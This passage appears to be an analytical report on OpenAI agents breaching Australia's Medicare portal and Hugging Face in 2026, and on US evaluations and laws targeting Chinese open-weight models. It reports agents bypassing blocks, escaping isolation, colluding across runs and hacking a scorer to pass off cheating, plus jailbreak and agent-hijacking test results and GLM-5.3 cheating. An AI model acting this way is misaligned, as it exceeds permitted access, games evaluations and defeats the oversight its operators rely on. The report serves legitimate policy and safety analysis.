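### The Medicare breach

On 18 June OpenAI's research team assigned an internal model to research public spending on medicines, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The agent was repeatedly blocked and looked for ways around the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance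 scheme. The portal belonged to another agency, Services Australia.

The agent read public and non-public files and wrote some files to the server. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the site to a yard with a low fence and said the agent had climbed the fence although nobody had asked it to.

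Australia depended heavily on OpenAI for the evidence against the company. Nobody in Australia noticed the breach, which OpenAI found when it reviewed billions of earlier runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, and the company told Services Australia by email on 10 September. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

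### What Albanese said, and to whom

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 September, when both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. He told reporters that he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach and had reported it in an unacceptable way. He set up a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

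One of the journalists asked whether a state was behind the agent's inquiry. There was little reason to suspect one, since the model was American, OpenAI had already admitted its role, and Albanese had just explained that the company's own research team had started the inquiry.

Albanese raised the breach again in his speech to the General Assembly, calling it unacceptable and using it to argue for AI standards, according to The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026). He also said that the UN's mission could not be left to the great powers or "sub-contracted to the world's richest companies". Earlier that week he had joined more than 20 signatories in calling for more safeguards on AI. AAP News' *'Wait and see'* reports that Donald Trump had rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together.

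Albanese was therefore openly at odds with Washington over AI policy, but the disagreement predated news of the breach. *Albanese to advocate AI slowdown calls to Trump at UN* (The Queenslander, 2026), published before the breach became public, reported that he hoped to discuss his concerns about AI with Trump. He does not seem to have complained to Washington about the breach itself, though he may have done so in private. Marles probably came closest to criticising the United States when he called the incident a warning about technology developed "without safeguards and without guardrails in place", but he did not say who was responsible for providing them.

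Australia had no good legal claim against the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that American officials directed the research or knew of the breach. If the agent ran on machines in the United States, the harm came from American territory, so this case is slightly closer to *Corfu Channel* than the hospital case is. But liability in *Corfu Channel* depended on the state's knowledge, and even OpenAI did not know about the breach until August. Australia would have had a stronger complaint if American officials had learned of it then and said nothing.

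Australia also had political reasons to leave Washington out of it. The United States is Australia's main ally, the harm was small, and OpenAI had admitted what happened. Australia may also have had to consider how Washington would react. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes a relationship already strained by Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its plans to charge platforms that carry Australian news. The experts it quotes discussed what Washington might do to Australia if Canberra regulated American AI companies more strictly. The article doesn't report any of them suggesting that Australia might demand something from Washington. One of them, the technology lawyer Henry Fraser, thought the government either expected no backlash or had decided that voters' worries mattered more.

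### What the released emails show

On 23 November Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The documents show that OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, in an inbox where the public can report security flaws. The cybersecurity team at Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. The team spent the following Monday checking the flaw and confirmed it was real on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

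Albanese's complaint about delay is justified, since OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach. Australian law now requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. His complaint about the inbox is only partly fair. OpenAI had used an address meant for outsiders who report flaws. It admitted in the email that a model had got into the server, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", which made the email easier to mistake for a routine tip. OpenAI should probably also have phoned someone in the government.

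The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to. OpenAI had most of the facts, so it could have told the public its own version first. A government that finds an intrusion itself can usually choose when to make an accusation.

Some of the criticism fell on Australia. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reported that the breach had exposed gaps in the country's own cyber defences. The government said it would look into why its security agencies had missed the intrusion. Marles later said the review had found very good protections in place, but the government has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

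### Rules aimed at the developer

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

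Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the plans for new rules that the government announced on 10 November. A new AI safety regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that broke safety and security obligations, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law.

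The review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The description doesn't require the company to have been running the model. Read literally, it could cover Alibaba if somebody else's Qwen agent broke into Services Australia. A court would have to decide which steps are reasonable for a developer that has no control over copies of its model, and would presumably look at testing and the decision to publish. The government has not yet written the offence into law, and the final wording could easily exclude such a case.

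Enforcement would also be easier against OpenAI than against many developers of open-weight models. OpenAI and an Australian partner, NextDC, want to build a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney and still need approval from the state government. Some experts quoted by The Straits Times expected the breach to make such approvals harder to get. A developer that publishes weights and has no business in Australia could ignore a fine.

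It is less clear whether OpenAI broke existing law. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". In November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically committed an offence. He did not answer directly, and called the breach's direct effects minor.

### The Hugging Face breach

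The July incident did more damage than the Medicare breach, but we can learn less from it about governments because it was mostly between two companies. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the company launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them made contact with one another. The agents got around controls meant to keep them isolated and offline, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

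Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI. The three found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off cheating as real solutions. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials but did not improve their scores. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had built only for internal research.

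Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried that the attacker had reached its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. For several days the public knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack but not whose agent it was, and no government appears to have accused anyone. OpenAI's admission came before suspicion had much time to build.

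OpenAI could have been careless without meaning any harm. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

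The independent report cannot settle this question. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary of the report that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the company's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, who say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, most of what the public knows about how well OpenAI supervised its agents comes from OpenAI.

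### Hugging Face's decision not to sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would not take legal action "at this time". In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he calls for American law to catch up with this kind of attack. He also mentions Anthropic, which had disclosed that its models broke into three websites during tests.

Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence under American law, but the law was written with human intruders in mind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. For now, the law treats an agent very differently.

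A criminal case would probably fail. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington says that a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, which he describes as going ahead while substantially certain that the crime would occur. The late-May warnings fall well short of showing that. The agents' reasoning does not show it either, because it is not evidence of what any person at OpenAI intended. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and had joined in anyway.

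A civil claim would have a better chance. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah says some people want AI companies to be strictly liable when an agent they deploy breaks out and causes damage. Others want courts to ask whether the company was negligent or the accident unforeseeable. OpenAI could argue that nothing like this had happened before, though Calo thinks later defendants will struggle to argue the same. OpenAI's August report would help a plaintiff because it describes the warnings the company had.

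### Did a Chinese model stop the attack?

After the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to examine its logs. The leading American models refused because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), on its own computers. Several headlines presented this as a Chinese model defending an American company.

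The newsletter ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate the attack afterwards, and the model does not seem to have stopped the attack as it happened. ChinaTalk cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports closely and found no evidence that open models had provided significant real-time defence.

The timing supports this. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July. This and the lack of useful results caused a sharp drop in activity against Hugging Face. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 the following week, according to the Reuters account that Global Times quoted.

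Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the model had helped the company contain the attack "very quickly". He may have meant that it sped up the search for what the agents had touched and which credentials to replace, not that it helped fight off the agents. That would still be a real benefit, and the American models had refused to provide it.

### Reactions in China

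Global Times, a nationalist Communist Party newspaper, used the story to criticise Washington's proposals to restrict Chinese models. In *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) quote one expert who says that American safeguards shut out the people defending a system, and another who says that cooperation between China and the United States is far more necessary than confrontation. They blame American policy on AI but do not accuse the American government of the attack.

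ChinaTalk found a range of views elsewhere. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day". On the social media site Weibo, state-led channels promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". ChinaTalk warns against assuming that Beijing ordered this, since Chinese media know that nationalism attracts readers.

Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, published a much more neutral account on 29 August. It drew on the investigators' reports and Western journalism, and treated the incident as a technical problem for the whole industry. In a separate article, the newspaper interviewed a researcher who recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat. A co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 thought the main lesson was that companies in critical fields need models they can run and control themselves,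 not simply that Chinese models beat American ones.

The harshest piece came on 30 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV. It described an "American disease", the belief of American technology leaders that their models are democratic and their safety standards are the world's. It called the result "a monster bred by the American path". This comes closer than anything else here to blaming a country for its AI. However, the essay is mainly about American politics and Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack. Its complaint is about who gets to define safety, and it objects that the United States labels cheaper and more open Chinese models as threats when they are really competitors.

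In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on his article, which appeared in the journal of China's internet regulator. Chen warned that some countries and organisations could now find flaws and carry out complex attacks quickly, which threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China or mention China's own hacking.

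Chen's article shows that AI models can be framed as a national-security issue without an incident. His argument relied only on the models' abilities and a suspicion of the people who controlled them. Both models are closed, so an American company decides who may use them. That gives a Chinese minister a reason for concern that would not apply to a model anyone can download. Chen presented China's open approach as the alternative.

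### The same harm from a downloaded model

Suppose a small consultancy had used an agent built on a downloaded open-weight model to research Australian spending on medicines, and the agent had broken into the same portal. This may soon be realistic. OpenAI says that other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. OpenAI competes with those models and may be biased, but its forecast is plausible.

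| | OpenAI's agents | An agent on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records | The developer has no records of the run, and the operator might never look |
| Identifying the operator | OpenAI admitted responsibility | Investigators might trace the traffic only as far as a rented server |
| Preventing a repeat | OpenAI isolated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack and tightened its monitoring | The developer could warn users and publish a safer version |
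| Answering questions | OpenAI briefed officials and sent an executive to parliament | The developer could describe its training and testing, but not what happened |

Without OpenAI's email, Australia would probably not have known about the breach, which Services Australia had missed for almost three months. If somebody had eventually noticed the strange files on the server, investigators would have had to work backwards from old traffic logs, without a company to explain them.

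The agent would also have had fewer checks on it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the July attack as unsafe, though OpenAI made this claim in hindsight and had left the guardrails off for the tests. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get such guardrails with them and has to build a substitute.

In one respect the developer would be easier to blame than in the hospital case, where a stranger had deliberately trained away the model's refusals. OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour partly to training, which had reinforced their habit of cheating and probing for weaknesses. If an open-weight model had the same habit, every copy would have it too, and someone could cause harm just by giving an unaltered copy an innocent task. The developer could not then blame a criminal, but it could still argue,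 often with good reason, that the consultancy had connected the agent to the internet and left it unsupervised.

The two rules differ on who should pay. The strict liability that Tokson describes would fall on the company that deploys an agent, here the consultancy, while Australia's proposed offence refers to the company that developed the model. OpenAI was both developer and deployer of its agents, so both rules would have applied to it and nobody had to choose between them.

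The home country's legal position would hardly change. China might have a case to answer over a Chinese model if its regulator had tested the model, found that it tended to break into systems and not disclosed this. Lawyers would disagree about whether China had a duty to disclose it.

Australia's restraint towards Washington is a poor guide to how it would treat Beijing, because the United States is an ally and OpenAI had confessed. Australia had already banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in early 2025. If investigators found traces of DeepSeek on the portal's server and no operator came forward, the journalist's question about a state actor would be much harder to answer, even though the operator could be a consultancy in Melbourne.

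## American reports and laws that treat Chinese models as a threat

American officials and researchers treated Chinese models as a threat well before AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems. They have tested the models, written reports about the danger and passed laws that keep DeepSeek out of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Some of the risks they describe exist because the models are Chinese. Others come from weak safeguards or published weights, and would also apply to an American model released the same way.

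### The government's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and on 30 September 2025 it published its findings on DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

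CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In this attack, which CAISI calls agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that the agent reads while doing its user's work. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

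The figure therefore measures a danger to people who use DeepSeek's models. It has little bearing on the hospital case, where the agent did what its own operator wanted, because a model that could not be hijacked could still have carried out that attack.

CAISI's test of jailbreaking is more relevant. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. An attacker with no technical skill could use R1-0528 without modifying it, but the difference would matter much less to an attacker with some skill, who could train away the refusals of any open-weight model.

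Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". It could not have shown that, because the only foreign models CAISI tested came from one Chinese company. The comparison also did not separate a model's country of origin from how it was released, because three of the four American models were closed.

### Later tests of Chinese models

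CAISI's later evaluations make it harder to generalise from DeepSeek to China. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026), while DeepSeek's own results had put the gap at about two months. The new model was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found a comparable American model cheaper than DeepSeek's. The 2026 evaluation covered ability and cost but gave no results for safeguards.

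CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the Zhipu AI model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. It reports that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks ever worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for stronger attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. A Chinese developer had evidently fixed much of the weakness behind the "12 times" figure.

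GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved building working exploits when CAISI didn't say the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI ran these safeguard tests on American models as ordinary customers get them, including any separate filters the developer uses. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without such filters. An American open-weight model run the same way would also have lacked them. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

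Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It captured the whole network in one of 10 attempts, but the network was undefended and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

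### Irregular's test of GLM-5.3

Irregular, an AI security research company, tested Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

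"At least once" is a generous standard, because a model can meet it with a single success in many attempts, but it is the right one for attackers who can keep trying until something works. Other organisations reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, the model Anthropic had restricted for fear of misuse. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but NIST also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

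Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 cheated. It repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to. OpenAI had traced its own agents' behaviour in July partly to a habit of cheating, so the fault is not unique to Chinese models. Zhipu had delayed the model's release by two weeks for more safety testing, and a harmed government would want to know what those tests found.

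### Which risks come from China

A model's origin shows most clearly in the political content of its answers. CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and English, and measured how often they repeated the Communist Party's talking points. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that on the Chinese-language questions R1 scored 9.3 percent and R1-0528 scored 25.7 percent, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. CAISI ran the models itself, so the bias was in the weights and would remain when someone downloaded them. The cause is fairly plain, since Chinese rules require developers to uphold "core socialist values".

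A second effect has more to do with security. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a request mentioned topics the party considers sensitive. Remler allows that some such effects may emerge from the training data without anyone engineering them. Those effects would still result from the model's origin but would not be sabotage.

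| Finding | Does it depend on the model being Chinese? |
|---|---|
| Answers repeat the party's positions | Yes, and downloading the model does not remove them |
| R1 writes less secure code when a request touches on sensitive topics | Probably, though perhaps not by design |
| Chinese authorities could demand data sent to DeepSeek's own service | Yes, but a copy run elsewhere need not send any |
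| R1-0528 is easy to hijack | No. GLM-5.2 is also Chinese and resisted every public attack |
| R1-0528 is easy to jailbreak | No. The developer gave it weak safeguards, and GLM-5.2 did better |
| Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 help with attacks | No. They combine ability with weak safeguards |
| Users can remove the safeguards | No. This applies to any open-weight model |

An agent that breaks into a hospital relies on the last two. Britain's AI Security Institute describes the same danger without referring to nationality. It measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and urges people with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

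### The argument of "Red Lines"

Daniel Remler published *Red Lines* in June 2026 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had previously led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology. He argues that Chinese AI threatens the United States in two ways. First, the Chinese state can use the models itself, such as for military purposes, surveillance or influence campaigns. Second, even when "no one in Beijing lifts a finger", the models can spread around the world through open weights and low prices, which makes other countries dependent on them and gives China leverage.

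The second route involves several dangers. Foreign software takes on the party's views and the models' security flaws. Companies that rely on a Chinese model become vulnerable to pressure from its developer. Hostile states, criminals and terrorists can also use the models for attacks, which Remler calls "proxy empowerment".

Remler accepts that any capable model without adequate safeguards poses some of these risks. But he says the most significant ones result from China's political system, in which no company can refuse the Communist Party. He relies partly on the National Intelligence Law, but that law does not make the acts of private companies acts of the state.

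He also answers the objection that running a model locally makes it safe. He concedes that the data then stays out of China and that some uses are less dangerous than others. But he says the local copy keeps its political bias and its vulnerability to hijacking, and that code a start-up writes with it may later end up with a defence contractor. The point about bias is sound, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 weakened the one about hijacking within weeks. That model came from the same political system, so the system cannot be what makes a model easy to hijack.

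### Does "Red Lines" blame China for harm it did not order?

Read strictly, the claim that the spread of Chinese models benefits the Chinese Communist Party mostly does not assign blame, because a state can gain from something without being at fault for it. Remler's six recommendations fit this reading. He wants the US government to publish risk assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, issue security alerts, set testing practices for cloud companies, run a classified testing programme, hold monthly meetings with allies and report twice a year on China's AI industry. He does not ask China to pay for anything, and none of the recommendations depends on proof that China did wrong.

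Some of the language goes further. Calling attackers who use Chinese models "proxies" makes their attacks sound like Chinese operations. A proxy normally acts on someone else's behalf, but the person who attacked the hospital was no more acting for Beijing than someone who misused Llama would be acting for Washington. The claim that no one needs to do anything has a similar effect. If the threat exists whatever Chinese officials do, no evidence about their conduct could clear them. That is acceptable in a risk assessment but would be unfair in an accusation.

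Remler also wants to judge Chinese models by what they can do, whether or not an American system is better. This makes sense for someone planning defences, who has to be ready for whatever attackers can use. But the comparison with American models matters a great deal for blame, because if the hospital's attacker could have done the same damage with an American open-weight model, the Chinese developer's decision to publish made little difference to the outcome.

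Remler's best evidence of fault concerns biology. On one benchmark of harmful biological questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98 percent to 6 percent between releases, and that of ByteDance's models fell from 96 percent to 7 percent. The refusals returned only after public benchmarks had exposed the drop. He concludes that Chinese developers add safety measures to match published scores, and notes that Chinese regulations nominally require guardrails against this kind of misuse. If officials check models for political content but neglect biological risks, a critic can fairly say that they had the means to do better. This would be a negligence complaint, much like a due diligence claim, and the harmed country would still have to show that the neglect contributed to a particular attack.

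### The case for using Chinese models

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter carried by the website Lawfare, opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), he responds to the Trump administration, not to Remler. He says American companies have reason to use Chinese models because they are cheaper, can run on the companies' own hardware, and have proved useful in cybersecurity, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2.

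Uren expected that open-weight models would soon be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and that someone would strip out their safeguards. He and Remler disagree less about this risk than about whether the spread of such models suits Beijing. Remler thinks that spreading AI extends the Chinese Communist Party's reach, while Uren doubts that the Chinese government will stay comfortable for long with its companies giving everyone powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

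Uren's view seems more plausible for hacking. An attacker can use a downloaded model against China as easily as against anyone else, and the Zhuhai hacker's agent probed about 40 systems in China. Remler has the better argument on dependence. A developer that has won over foreign companies can change the licence of its next model, and those companies may find it costly to switch to another developer.

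Uren cites an Axios report in which a source close to the administration said that leading American AI companies or their allies lobby it every three to five months to ban open-weight models. These companies could profit from a ban, so their warnings, even if correct, need checking against tests by people who would not. The British and American government tests partly provide that check, though Lutnick's comments show that CAISI's findings also serve a policy of promoting American AI.

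### "Beijing's AI Playbook"

Two Republican-led committees of the House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. They did so mainly because Airbnb's chief executive had said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

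The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after official warnings because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and people who use that product may never learn where the model came from.

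Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one would take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. They do not appear to accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

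The report's foreword turns from the companies' dependence to attacks on other people, and the chairmen call South Korea an early warning. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that an attacker breached at least seven financial institutions there in late September and early October and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. The chairmen point out that the attacker used a Chinese tool for testing network defences, which ran on a DeepSeek model.

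*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found the attacker's tools included two American products, Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Code, as well as Zhipu's GLM-5.3. CrowdStrike thought the culprit might be a Chinese speaker who wanted money, and Korean police were still trying to establish whether it was one person or a group. The same evidence would support a warning about American AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, instead concluded that people without special skills can now easily use AI to hack.

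### The bans in the 2026 defence act

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, which became law in December 2025, gave the secretary of defense 30 days to order the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the Pentagon's systems and devices. It also forbids contractors to use the AI in their work for the department. The ban extends to High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and to any company that High Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20 percent of.

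The section is much looser for other companies. The secretary has to consider guidance against AI from companies that are based in or controlled by China or another "covered nation", or that appear on certain American blacklists. The secretary must also determine that the AI poses a risk to national security. The law therefore does not automatically ban Qwen, Kimi or GLM from the Pentagon.

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* requires the director of national intelligence to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from intelligence agencies' national security systems. This wording clearly covers DeepSeek's chatbot. It less clearly covers weights that an agency has downloaded and runs on its own machines, although section 1532 would cover those at the Pentagon.

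Both sections allow exceptions for research and national security, and the Pentagon can also get a waiver for "mission critical functions". Neither section mentions an attack, requires proof that DeepSeek did anything wrong, or gives anyone a claim against it.

Other governments have restricted DeepSeek for similar reasons. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about two months. Taiwan and Australia barred government bodies from using the company's products, as did the Czech Republic in July 2025. These measures mainly concern data and government security, so they do little about someone abroad who runs a downloaded copy of the model.

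### Proposals since then

A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 defines derivative models, and the House has a separate proposal, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670).

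The House committees made 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), these would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and would create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would help a hospital find out whether its own software contained Qwen, but attackers would not supply one for their own software.

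The Trump administration has also threatened to put more Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the blacklist that the Biden administration used against NSO. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and listings were "on the table", and Uren thought some listings seemed certain. By November the House committees were still recommending that Washington penalize companies that copy American models, which suggests the threat had led to little.

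Zhipu's experience suggests that putting a developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List would not do much to stop its models from spreading. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, and the company has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing restricts what American companies may supply to Zhipu, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading the models Zhipu gives away.

### Tracing a model through retraining

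A hypothetical example shows why Congress might want to define derivative models. An American travel company downloads Qwen, trains it further on the company's customer records and connects it to the refund system. The agent runs on servers in Virginia. A fraudster sends it a complaint containing hidden instructions, and the agent forwards the card details of thousands of Canadian customers.

Canada would have little reason to start with China. The travel company chose the model, trained it, gave it access to card details and could have switched it off. To find out whether Alibaba shared the blame, Canadian investigators could give the same message to an unaltered copy of Qwen with the same tools. If that copy also obeyed, the weakness probably came from Alibaba; otherwise, the travel company's training probably introduced it. Neither result would show whether the Chinese state was involved.

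A Pentagon contractor could probably use the travel company's model under the 2026 act, because the automatic ban covers only DeepSeek, High Flyer and its affiliates. Even if the secretary issued guidance against Alibaba's AI, the contractor could argue that an American company had developed this version. A definition of derivative models could rule out that argument, but it would have to specify at what point in a series of modified versions a model no longer counts as Chinese.

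A narrow definition of a Chinese model might cover only models that still contain weights from a Chinese original, which investigators could often check by comparing the files. A broader definition might also cover models distilled from a Chinese model, which are much harder to identify. Even the narrow definition would cover many American models, because American developers often build on Chinese ones.

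DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, DeepSeek's retrained version of Meta's Llama, raises the opposite problem. Comparing weights would trace the model to the United States, but section 1532 bans it from the Pentagon because DeepSeek developed it. The ban makes sense if Congress is worried about what DeepSeek may have added. It would make less sense as a judgement about where the model's dangerous abilities came from, since some may have been in Llama already.

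### Accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

American officials also say that much of what Chinese models can do came from American ones. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) wrote to Airbnb of "large-scale theft" by Chinese AI laboratories when they opened their investigation in April. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) described unauthorised distillation. The China committee had earlier called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation unlawfully, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform for distilling American models on a large scale.

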